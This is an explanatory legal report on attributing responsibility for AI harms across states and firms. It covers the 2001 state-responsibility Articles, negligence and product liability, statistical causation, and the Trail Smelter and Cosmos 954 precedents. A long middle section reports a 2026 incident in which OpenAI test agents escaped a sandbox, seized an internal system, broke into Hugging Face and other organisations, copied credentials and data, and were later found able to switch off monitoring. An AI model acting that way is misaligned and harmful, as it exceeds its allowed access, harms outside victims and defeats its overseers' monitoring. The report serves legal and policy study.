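# How responsibility for an AI catastrophe would be attributed across states and firms

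## What attribution means and who could be blamed for an AI catastrophe

Attribution means determining who is responsible for an event. When AI causes harm, this involves finding out whose system it was and deciding who owes the victims redress. An AI catastrophe is an event in which an AI system's behavior is a main cause of mass death, or of losses too large for any one company to pay. None has happened so far, but the law that would apply is mostly old. It includes rules on when a state must repair an injury to another state and when a company must pay people it has hurt.

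These rules work best when one identifiable party committed a single identifiable act in one country, which is seldom the case with AI systems. A company in one country may train a model, a company in another may build it into a product, and a third company may rent out the computers it runs on, while the people harmed live somewhere else.

### The three senses of attribution

Attribution has a technical, a legal and a political sense, and disputes over cyberattacks have shown how easily people confuse them. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by Chinese and European lawyers, distinguishes these senses. Technical attribution means using logs, records and other traces to establish whose system caused the harm. Legal attribution means treating conduct as that of a particular state or company under a rule of law.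 Political attribution means publicly naming a culprit, with or without proof that a court would accept. Governments make the same distinctions. Costa Rica, in its official position on cyber operations, describes political attribution as a state's discretionary decision. Canada says that a state has no duty to publish its grounds for an accusation, in a statement collected with those of other governments by the CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Estonia.

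One kind of attribution can succeed where another fails. Suppose an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out long tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser, wipes the records of a port in country P. Investigators trace the traffic to a rented server and then to a criminal gang in country Q, so technical attribution has succeeded. P's government publicly accuses Q and its allies join in, so political attribution has succeeded too, at least among those allies. Yet a legal claim that the attack was Q's own act would fail if P could show only that Q's police knew about the gang and left it alone. According to Chen and colleagues, hackers' conduct does not become the state's because the state tolerates, shelters or encourages them, or even gives them money and tools. Sergey Sayapin, in *International Law for a Fragile World* (2026), observes that investigators may need months to trace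 an operation, and that governments may still disagree about responsibility afterward.

The distinction matters most when a state wants to retaliate. An injured state may take countermeasures, which means suspending an obligation it owes to the wrongdoer in order to make the wrongdoer stop or pay. It may take them only against a state that is legally responsible, so a public accusation is not enough. A government that retaliates against the wrong state may itself act unlawfully.

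How much proof an accusing state needs is unsettled. The paper's European authors hold that international law sets no standard outside court and that the accuser bears the risk of being wrong. Their Chinese colleagues want a minimum threshold but concede that nobody has defined one. In court, the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, has required "fully conclusive" evidence for accusations of exceptional gravity. The injured state generally carries the burden of proof. Some scholars would shift it to the state whose infrastructure the attack came from, since that state can see more, but all four authors agree that this is not current law. After an AI catastrophe, the best evidence would probably be a company's internal logs, held in a country with little reason to hand them over.

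### Who might have to answer

The table lists the parties a claimant would consider and the usual legal route for holding each responsible. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable measures to stop activities under its control from seriously harming other states.

| Party | Part in the event | How it might come to answer |
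|---|---|---|
| Developer | Built the model and its safeguards | Lawsuit for negligence or for a defective product |
| Deployer | Put the model to use and set its permissions | Lawsuit for negligence, or a product claim if it sold the system on |
| Cloud host | Rented out the computers | Lawsuit for negligence, if it ignored clear warnings |
| User or thief | Gave the harmful instruction, or stole the model | Prosecution or lawsuit, if anyone can find them |
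| Home state | Had legal authority over the developer | Claim by another state that it failed in due diligence |
| A state that runs the system | Operated it through an army, agency or contractor | State responsibility for the conduct itself |

The list omits the AI system because neither national nor international law recognises it as a legal person that could owe damages, as *Liability regimes in the age of AI* points out. One party can also fill several rows. A developer that runs its own agent is also the deployer, and a government that trains a model for its army is developer, deployer and state.

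### When a state answers

Under Article 2 of the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, a state commits an international wrong when conduct attributable to it breaches an obligation it owes. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted the Articles after about half a century of work. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat the rules on attribution as customary law, which binds states through their general practice. A responsible state must end the wrong and make reparation.

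Article 4 covers the easy case, in which whatever an organ of the state does in its official capacity is the state's act, whether the organ is an army or a town council. Under Article 7, this is true even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, a paper on AI and international law, Chesterman (2021) interprets these rules as covering AI systems that government agencies and their subcontractors use, even when a system goes beyond its intended limits. If a military command told an AI agent to map a foreign power grid and the agent switched the grid off, the state could not disown the shutdown by arguing that nobody ordered it.

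A state might instead plead force majeure under Article 23, which applies when an unforeseen event beyond the state's control prevents it from meeting an obligation. But the excuse fails if the state's own conduct helped cause the situation, or if the state had assumed the risk. A government that knowingly released an agent it could not predict would have trouble on both counts.

Article 5 extends the rule to bodies outside the government to which national law gives some governmental authority. Chen and colleagues mention private firms under contract for national cyber defence. The state is responsible only for what such a firm does when using that authority. If a company screened travellers for a border agency with an AI model and sold the same model to shops, a wrongful refusal at the border would be attributed to the state, but a failure in a shop would not.

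Article 8 attributes private conduct to a state when the people concerned act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Most courts and scholars read "control" narrowly, using the effective control test, under which the state must have directed or controlled the specific operation. Chesterman doubts that the rule applies much to truly autonomous systems. Article 8 also refers to "a person or group of persons", and an AI agent is neither. A claimant would presumably have to show that the state controlled the people who ran the agent and that the harm was part of the operation they ran for the state.

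Article 11 applies after the fact, when a state "acknowledges and adopts" conduct as its own. The standard example is the seizure of the United States embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice did not treat the militants' initial attack as Iran's act, though it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy. The occupation became an act of Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities had endorsed it and decided to prolong it. Mere approval would not be enough. According to Chen and colleagues, the state must clearly and explicitly assume responsibility at the highest level of government, so a minister who celebrated an attack that brought down a rival's payment system would not have made the attack the state's own.

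The reasoning in Tehran also applies to the home state of a private AI developer that causes harm. A company's conduct is not attributed to a state merely because the company is incorporated there or the government owns shares in it. By default, then, the home state is not responsible for what the model did, but it is responsible for its own omissions if it had a duty to prevent the harm and did too little.

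### When a company answers

Victims can bring civil claims directly against a company in a national court, under national law. They can seldom sue a foreign government this way, because sovereign immunity generally keeps one state's courts from trying another state. Claims under the 2001 Articles are separate and usually belong to the injured state, which may decide for diplomatic reasons not to bring them.

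In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A developer might fail to take reasonable care by releasing an agent without testing whether it would break into systems outside its task. What counts as reasonable depends partly on what the industry does, and Chesterman notes that technical standards help courts decide it. A developer is therefore in a weak position if it skipped a test its competitors all run, but has a decent defence if it ran the same inadequate tests as everyone else.

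Under strict liability, the defendant pays whether or not it was careless. According to *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), strict liability took hold in product cases because negligence had become harder to prove as products grew more complex. The victim must still show that the product was defective, and one common test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided or limited a foreseeable risk. For a large AI model, this test brings back much of the difficulty of proof, because the victim has to propose a better design for a system that its own makers only partly understand. The paper considers that burden unfeasible in some cases.

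Product law spares victims from having to work out who should finally pay. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), every party in the chain of commerce is liable to the injured person, and the court leaves them to settle that question among themselves. The same paper notes that the lines between roles are often blurry for general-purpose AI, which makes the settlement harder. The rule also helps victims less if the liable parties are in countries whose courts will not enforce the judgment.

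### Why causation is hard to prove

On either track, someone has to connect the harm to the defendant. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, described two steps for doing this in a 2026 article on AI in state cyber operations. Factual causation requires that the harm would not have happened "but for" the conduct. Legal causation requires that the link be direct and foreseeable enough to justify holding someone responsible.

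Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second *International AI Safety Report*, prepared with help from more than a hundred experts, that AI harms are hard to trace to particular design choices. Responsibility is spread among developers, application builders, deployers and users, and agents that work with less human oversight add to the uncertainty. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), attributed part of the difficulty to the opacity of both the models and the companies that build them.

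The "but for" question shows the trouble most plainly. An engineer can often test whether a different valve would have held. An AI agent may act differently each time it runs, and what it does depends on the files and web pages it happens to read. A court could therefore get only a statistical answer. Imagine that experts replay an incident 1,000 times and the agent attacks the hospital in 90 runs without a certain safeguard and in 30 runs with it. If the safeguard never provokes an attack, 60 of the 90 attacks trace to its absence:

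(90 − 30) / 90 ≈ 67%

A civil court that asks whether causation is more likely than not could find for the victim. If the agent had attacked in 60 runs with the safeguard, the share of attacks attributable to leaving it out would fall to 33% and the claim would fail, even though leaving it out would still have made an attack 50% more likely. Either calculation is possible only if someone kept the exact model version and a record of everything the agent saw, and the defendant hands them over.

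Often nobody will have kept the records needed to trace responsibility. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon", from earlier research, for the limit of what each company can see, which is usually little beyond its own contractual partners. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of the same supply chains, describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which records are poor and each participant can plausibly blame another.

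Lawyers disagree about how much this weakens the law. Marques argues that complexity does not cancel responsibility. On this view, a state that deploys an AI cyber capability without adequate testing should answer for the predictable results, and manipulation by outsiders breaks the chain of causation only when it is highly sophisticated or unprecedented. Sayapin thinks the problem goes deeper, because the law assigns responsibility to an actor, while the harm arises from many systems interacting. Marques seems right about the rule, since harm can be foreseeable whatever the operator intended and however the machine reached its decision. But the rule can't be applied until someone has identified the operator, and here Sayapin's worry has more force. Chesterman's remedy for that problem is a global requirement that the conduct of any AI system remain traceable to an entity with a presence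 in at least one state.

### An invented catastrophe

In a hypothetical case, Firm A, in State X, builds an AI agent system, and Firm B, in State Y, deploys it. The system disables hospital and payment systems in thirty countries, causing $300 billion in losses. Ten days pass before anyone knows whose system it was. Firm A can pay $40 billion and has $1 billion of insurance.

For those ten days technical attribution has failed, but any government can still accuse a rival on the second morning, and some probably would. Once the logs have been traced to Firm B, and through it to Firm A, legal responsibility can be assessed. Under the 2001 Articles, the conduct is the companies' own unless an organ or contractor of one of the two states was exercising public authority through the system, or a government directed the operation or later claimed it as its own. Victims would sue both firms. Firm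 A would blame the permissions that Firm B gave the agent, Firm B would blame the model, and both could be right. Governments of the thirty countries could separately accuse State X or State Y of failing to exercise due diligence, but would have to prove what each state neglected to do.

Firm A's $40 billion is about 13% of the loss. If a court held it liable for the whole loss, it would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes.

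## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents that reached the internet and entered other companies' systems. They got furthest into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The damage was nowhere near catastrophic, but the case is good evidence on technical attribution, because Hugging Face knew within days that an AI system had attacked it and did not know whose system it was.

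OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain them. A research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the break-in at Hugging Face, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out some of it. By OpenAI's account, the agents were looking for the answers to their test problems. They copied credentials, four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets on its platform.

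### The sequence of events

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents have reached the internet without permission. At about this time, an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to a test run and advise that the run need not stop |
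| 5 July | OpenAI finds that someone has taken administrator control of an internal system, and takes the system offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
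| 19 July | Another monitoring alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find that it matches |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |

Fifty-five days passed between 26 May and the match on 20 July. For much of that time, different people at OpenAI knew different important parts of the story. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and getting online. On-call staff traced the alert to a test in which agents were communicating through an internal system before making the 27 June decision that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) singled out. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of that communication in early July. On 17 July, OpenAI was asking about the attack as a worried customer,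 although its own agents had carried it out.

### How the two companies found the source

Hugging Face had plenty of evidence about what happened. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous system that carried out many thousands of actions, and reported that the company had analysed a log of more than 17,000 events. A fuller timeline, published on 28 July, covered about 17,600 actions, which investigators had reconstructed from logs that the agent left on a code sandbox, according to the passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

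Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the intrusion. It guessed, almost correctly, that the software around the model came from security research. But it thought the attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model or a freely downloadable one without restrictions, and it did not list a developer's own test as a possibility. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement without accusing anyone.

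OpenAI began its investigation with its own network. An alert on 19 July led to a clean-up, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

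The server name was a strong lead that Hugging Face might eventually have followed to OpenAI on its own, but it only showed where traffic had passed through. A criminal who had broken into OpenAI's network, or an employee misusing it, could have left the same trace. Ruling those out required knowing which test was running, which model was driving it and what staff had asked it to do, and only OpenAI had those records. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes OpenAI as having filled in the part that Hugging Face couldn't.

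Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. In the technical report, OpenAI describes finding the credentials first and then contacting Hugging Face. Both may be partly right, since OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and Hugging Face supplied the confirmation. The difference could matter in court, because a company that finds and reports its own fault looks more careful than one that hears of it from the victim.

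Nearly all the evidence about OpenAI's side still comes from OpenAI, although the company let outsiders check part of it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) based *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They stated that, apart from redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their review covers only 26 June to 13 July, so it leaves out the warnings of May, and it examines the agents' behavior rather than the decisions of OpenAI's managers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had set that period. The security firm CrowdStrike also checked some of the findings, but it was assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

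Identification would have been much harder if OpenAI had kept quiet or deleted its records. It could also fail with an honest developer, because an agent that can disable monitoring may leave gaps in the developer's logs for the period investigators need. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. California's attorney general later cited this disclosure, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

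### Victims who learned of it from OpenAI

Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems itself, but other organisations may have learned of theirs only because OpenAI told them. California alleges that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and that some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. Stanciuc reported that the state lists earlier incidents at RubyGems, a repository of software packages; the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia; and DseWiki, a German site. The state also alleges that agents took data from Australian government websites.

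One of the Australian cases involved a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent got into it in June, and Australia found out from an email, according to the headline of a report by Bot Mutiny, a website that covers AI incidents.

A foreign victim can't compel an American company to search its logs merely because something odd happened on a server in Canberra. If the developer doesn't tell the victim about the intrusion, the victim may attribute it to an ordinary hacker and stop investigating.

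### Why a nonprofit sued first

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim. California's computer crime law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, lets the owner of a computer system sue someone who enters it without permission and causes a loss. But Hugging Face had not sued as of the end of September. Tyler Whitmer, the founder of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, told *Wired* that there were "structural reasons" for this, but he is not quoted explaining them. One possible reason is that OpenAI is a Hugging Face customer, and Hugging Face may prefer a private arrangement to a lawsuit.

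LASST sued instead, on 29 September, in San Francisco Superior Court. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the defendants are OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation. LASST accuses them of breaking the computer crime law by entering Hugging Face's systems, taking or using its data and introducing harmful code. It asks for no damages, but it wants an injunction, a court order that would forbid OpenAI from knowingly entering computers without authorisation, either directly or through its agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

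The agents did not hack LASST, so it needed another basis for suing. It used California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices but requires a private plaintiff to show an injury of its own. The injury LASST claims is the dozens of hours it says its staff spent briefing regulators, civil society groups and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023, in a case the California Medical Association had brought against an insurer, that diverted staff time can be enough if it was not spent preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI could still argue that such briefings are LASST's ordinary work, so the incident did not divert any staff time.

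### The ban on blaming the AI

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Suppose a driverless delivery robot crashes through a shop window. Without section 1714.46, the delivery company might argue that no employee chose the route and that the robot caused the damage on its own. The section bars that defense. The shop still has to prove the rest of its case, for example that the company skipped a safety test and that this led to the crash. The company can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the accident, or that a vandal had tampered with the robot. The section removes one defense but doesn't create a new kind of liability.

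*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's position that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." OpenAI both built and ran the agents, so it easily fits the section's description of a defendant, but two difficulties remain.

One question is what OpenAI knew. The computer crime law punishes someone who *knowingly* enters a system without permission or causes another to enter it. Section 1714.46 bars OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted alone, but not from arguing that nobody at the company knew they were inside Hugging Face until 20 July. LASST replies, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and failed to rein them in. The events of May and June give this some support. But knowing that agents have escaped a test network is different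 from knowing that they are breaking into a particular company, and a judge may require proof that OpenAI knew of more than the escape.

The other difficulty is that the section refers to harm to the plaintiff. The agents harmed Hugging Face directly, while LASST lost staff time because of what it chose to do afterward. OpenAI could argue that the section does not cover a plaintiff whose loss is so indirect. That objection would not apply if Hugging Face sued.

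### California's suit and the official inquiries

California sued on 16 November, in the same court. Attorney General Rob Bonta claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which in California law means roughly an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of a considerable number of people. He also claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing. Neither claim depends on whether OpenAI knew about Hugging Face at the time, so California avoids LASST's trouble with the word "knowingly". Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that the BBC described the suit as apparently the first by a US state over the incident.

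Bonta cites more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing, a count that Stanciuc traces to what OpenAI told the attorney general's office. The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits from the practices it objects to, and fines of $2,500 per violation. The size of the fines depends on what a court counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the total would be

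80 × $2,500 = $200,000,

which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court instead counted every person whom OpenAI had misled, and there were a million of them, the total would be $2.5 billion.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It cited its technical report, the outside review and stronger safeguards as evidence that it has taken the problem seriously.

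MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that in early August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve all materials relating to the intrusion. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Bonta sent one in September. California now complains that OpenAI answered with mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. If that is accurate, even OpenAI's home state, which can legally demand documents, could not easily learn much beyond the company's published account.

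On 28 September, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, as part of a suit it had brought in June. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers in general, not specifically over the Hugging Face intrusion.

European law may not apply to the tests. Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before a company puts it on the market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the prototype. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a regulator could argue that the tests became real-world testing when the agents got out. OpenAI could answer that the phrase refers to trials deliberately held outside the laboratory. OpenAI would have a harder time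 claiming the exemption for GPT-5.6 Sol if it was already offering that model in Europe.

By early December, neither California case appears to have produced a ruling on OpenAI's liability, and neither plaintiff is reported to be seeking money for Hugging Face. Unless it has settled privately with OpenAI, Hugging Face is paying for its own repairs.

### Rogue agents or management decisions

Press reports often call the agents "rogue", which puts the blame on the AI system rather than its developer. OpenAI's explanation is more careful but also tends to shift blame away from the company. OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by a rare combination of circumstances, including test tasks that the agents could not solve and messages that drew other agents away from their assigned goals. The agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in outside software. Bonta instead calls the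 attack the "predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

An AI system can't owe damages, so the legal dispute is about what people at OpenAI did and failed to do. The agents' own behavior is a poor guide to who is right. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things." LASST, citing the METR and Redwood review, points to written reasoning in which some agents described their conduct as out of scope and unethical.

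Much of the case against OpenAI comes from its own chronology. Agents took administrator control of an internal system on 26 June, and the next day staff let the test continue. OpenAI discovered the takeover on 5 July and was testing again two days later. It now accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It has also reported that the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold under the settings it uses in ChatGPT, and that the automatic review system in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI offers these findings as reassurance about its products, but a claimant could use them to show that a precaution was available and would probably have worked.

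OpenAI had a good reason to leave those protections off, because testing with them on would understate what a model can do for someone who removes them. But leaving them off meant relying more heavily on the other protections, including the sandbox, which OpenAI had just seen fail.

OpenAI's best defence concerns causation. It did more than restart the tests. On 5 and 6 July it withdrew the shared login that agents had misused, closed the routes they had taken and told the software's maker about the flaw. The agents then got out through a separate flaw that nobody knew about. Repairing the known flaw, as many careful companies would have done, could not have prevented the intrusion, but keeping the tests off would have.

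A court would therefore have to define the foreseeable risk. If it was one particular flaw, OpenAI had dealt with it. If it was that capable agents would keep looking for a way out, one repair offered little protection, since OpenAI had already seen its agents get out in May and take over an internal system in June. The broader description seems better, because negligence law usually requires that the defendant could foresee the kind of harm, but not the exact route.

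A further, less certain point against OpenAI is that its inaction in May and June may have made the July intrusion more likely, as well as failing to stop it. The agents that set up a new way of exchanging messages on 8 July had gone through training during the weeks when earlier agents were already messaging one another and reaching the internet. OpenAI reports this but does not say that the training caused the later behavior. To test whether it did, experts would have to train a comparable model without that exposure and compare the two, and OpenAI holds the materials they would need.

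The claim that every lab faces the same challenge is relevant to what counts as reasonable care, but labs facing the same challenge may have taken different precautions. OpenAI would have to show that other developers would also have carried on after an alert like the one on 27 June.

### No claim between states

The incident crossed borders, but no government appears to have treated it as a dispute between states. American authorities acted against OpenAI under domestic law. Australia does not appear to have made a legal claim against the United States, although the agents entered Australian government websites.

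Such a claim would have been weak. OpenAI is a private company that was testing its own models, and there is no sign that an American agency directed the tests, so the agents' conduct was not attributable to the United States. Australia could have accused the United States of failing to exercise due diligence, but it would have struggled to show that Washington ought to have stopped an intrusion that OpenAI had not recognised. That defence will be less persuasive if similar agents enter another Australian portal in 2027, because the American government now knows that a developer's internal tests can reach foreign systems. Australia could then ask what Washington did with that knowledge.

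A foreign government can also sue the company directly, since sovereign immunity does not stop a state from suing in another state's courts. In a separate matter, the Canadian province of British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco over a school shooting, arguing that the company could have prevented the attack by warning police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT.

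Governments also stayed quiet partly because of the timing and the victim. From 16 to 20 July, the public knew that an autonomous AI system had broken into a well-known company, but nobody had identified the culprit. Hugging Face claimed only what its evidence supported. If the agents had disabled a ministry's network during a diplomatic crisis, officials might have blamed a rival state within hours, and the company holding the logs that could have corrected them did not yet know it was involved.

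## The Trail Smelter and the Cosmos 954 satellite, where a state paid

No government made a claim against another over the Hugging Face intrusion, but states have occasionally paid each other for damage that crossed a border. Canada paid the United States in the 1930s for crops and trees damaged by a private company's fumes. The Soviet Union paid Canada in 1981 after its nuclear-powered satellite broke up over Canada. In both cases the paying state had signed a treaty accepting responsibility before anyone settled how much it owed.

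### The fumes from Trail

The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada ran a zinc and lead smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the border with Washington State. Smelting released sulphur dioxide, a gas that injures plants. The company built two 409-foot chimneys in 1925 and 1927 and greatly increased its output. By 1930 it was emitting about 20,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a month, and some of the gas travelled down the Columbia River valley into American farmland and forest.

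The dispute was at first between the company and its neighbours. J. H. Stroh, who farmed a few miles south of the border, made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that its fumes were doing damage, and paid a number of farmers. These settlements stopped after August 1928, when local people formed an association whose members needed the consent of most of its board to settle.

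In 1928 the two governments referred the dispute to the International Joint Commission, which they had created under a 1909 treaty on their shared waters. In 1931 the commission unanimously recommended $350,000 in compensation for all damage up to the start of 1932. The company installed equipment to capture more of the sulphur, but in 1933 the American government complained that the damage was continuing.

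The governments then signed a convention at Ottawa in April 1935. Canada agreed to "cause to be paid" the $350,000, wording that let it pass the bill to the company. Both sides agreed to let a tribunal of three decide whether the smelter had done further damage since 1932, what compensation was due and how the smelter should operate in future, and they promised to carry out its decision. The tribunal issued its main awards in 1938 and 1941, reprinted in UNRIAA's *Trail smelter case* (1952). It described Canada as having "assumed by the Convention an international responsibility" for the damage. Canada had thus conceded before the arbitrators met that it would answer for a private company, whereas the victims of an AI catastrophe would probably have to fight over whether a home state must do so at all.

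### How the tribunal traced the damage

Canada argued that the fumes had done no damage after 1 January 1932. Each government had installed automatic recorders to measure sulphur dioxide in the valley and had run experiments that exposed crops to the gas. The expert witnesses reached opposite conclusions on most questions of cause. They agreed that the trees were in poor condition, but American experts mainly blamed the gas, while Canadian experts blamed insects, disease, drought, fire and bad logging. The tribunal thought the witnesses were honest but suspected that both sides had overstated their case.

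The tribunal learned more from the gas recorders than from the experts. Witnesses for both governments believed that surface winds carried the gas down the valley. If so, it should have reached distant stations later than near ones, but the instruments often registered it almost simultaneously at places many miles apart. The tribunal therefore rejected this theory. It concluded that the gas travelled in a stream of higher air, and that the morning sun warmed the ground and so mixed the gas down to the surface along the whole valley at once. It could test the theory because both governments had collected continuous measurements and handed them over. After the Hugging Face intrusion, by contrast, only OpenAI held the decisive records.

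Valuing the damage was harder because neither government had surveyed the timber as of 1 January 1932, the date from which compensation ran. The tribunal started from a Canadian engineer's survey of 1927–28 and adjusted it for later fires, fumes, insects and growth. It followed a US Supreme Court rule that a wrongdoer should not escape paying merely because the victim cannot prove the exact amount. Under that rule, the amount can be reasonably inferred from the evidence but not guessed.

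The 1938 award gave the United States $78,000 for the period to October 1937, of which $62,000 was for farmland and other open land and $16,000 for timberland. In 1941 the tribunal found no damage in the three years after that. Canada's total, leaving out a little interest, was

$350,000 + $78,000 = $428,000.

The tribunal also rejected several American claims. It found no proof that the fumes had harmed livestock, apart from the loss of feed, or property in the town of Northport, and it refused to reimburse the government for its investigations. It also refused to compensate local businesses whose customers had become poorer, calling such losses "too indirect, remote, and uncertain to be appraised". In the invented case, much of the $300 billion might be sales lost by firms whose own computers never failed, and a tribunal that followed the Trail award closely would award most of those firms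 nothing.

### Why Canada answered for a company

After ruling on past damage, the tribunal had to decide whether the smelter must avoid causing more. In 1941 it held that a state may not "use or permit the use of its territory" in a way that lets fumes injure another state, if the case is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. Because no international court had decided an air pollution case before, the tribunal relied on legal scholars and on the US Supreme Court's decisions in disputes between American states, including Georgia's suit against copper smelters in Tennessee.

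The tribunal then held Canada "responsible in international law for the conduct of the Trail Smelter." It reasoned that Canada had a duty, apart from the 1935 convention, to see that a smelter on its territory behaved consistently with Canada's own obligations. It did not claim that the company was part of the Canadian state.

Lawyers have cited that finding ever since, but it was easy to make because Canada did not dispute that a state must protect others from injurious acts committed on its territory, and had already promised to carry out the tribunal's decision. The tribunal did not ask whether Canadian officials had been careless, so its award could support either a rule that a state is responsible whenever serious harm leaves its territory or a milder rule that a state must only take reasonable care to prevent such harm. Later courts adopted the milder rule.

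Besides awarding damages, the tribunal ordered a trial scheme in 1938 that required the company to employ a meteorologist approved by two technical consultants and to keep monitoring instruments running. The tribunal could impose these terms because the government with authority over the company had agreed to enforce them. An equivalent order after an AI incident might place outside inspectors in a developer's testing programme.

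### Cosmos 954

On 24 January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, came down over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across parts of the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (Canada's Department of External Affairs, 1981) contains Canada's claim and the agreement that ended the dispute. Canada complained that the Soviet Union had given no warning. The Soviet ambassador told Canadian officials on the day of the crash that there should be no sizeable hazard, but some of the recovered fragments were radioactive enough to kill.

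Technical attribution was easy. Moscow had launched the satellite openly, one fragment carried Cyrillic lettering, and Soviet representatives acknowledged that the debris was theirs.

Legal responsibility was almost as simple, because both countries had joined the 1972 Space Liability Convention. Under Article II, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the surface of the Earth. Absolute liability is strict liability with very few defences. Canada did not have to show that Soviet engineers had designed the reactor badly or that anyone had broken a rule. A state also counts as a launching state if a launch uses its territory or facilities, so a government can owe compensation for damage caused by a private company's satellite.

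Canada still had to show damage of a kind the convention covers, essentially death, injury or harm to property. It argued that radioactive debris had damaged property by making land unfit for use. The two governments settled, so the Soviet Union never had to contest this before a tribunal.

The search and clean-up lasted until October 1978, and Canada claimed less than half of what it had spent.

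| Phase (1978) | Spent (C$) | Claimed (C$) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January to 20 April | 12,048,239 | 4,414,349 |
| 21 April to 15 October | 1,921,905 | 1,626,826 |
| Total | 13,970,144 | 6,041,175 |

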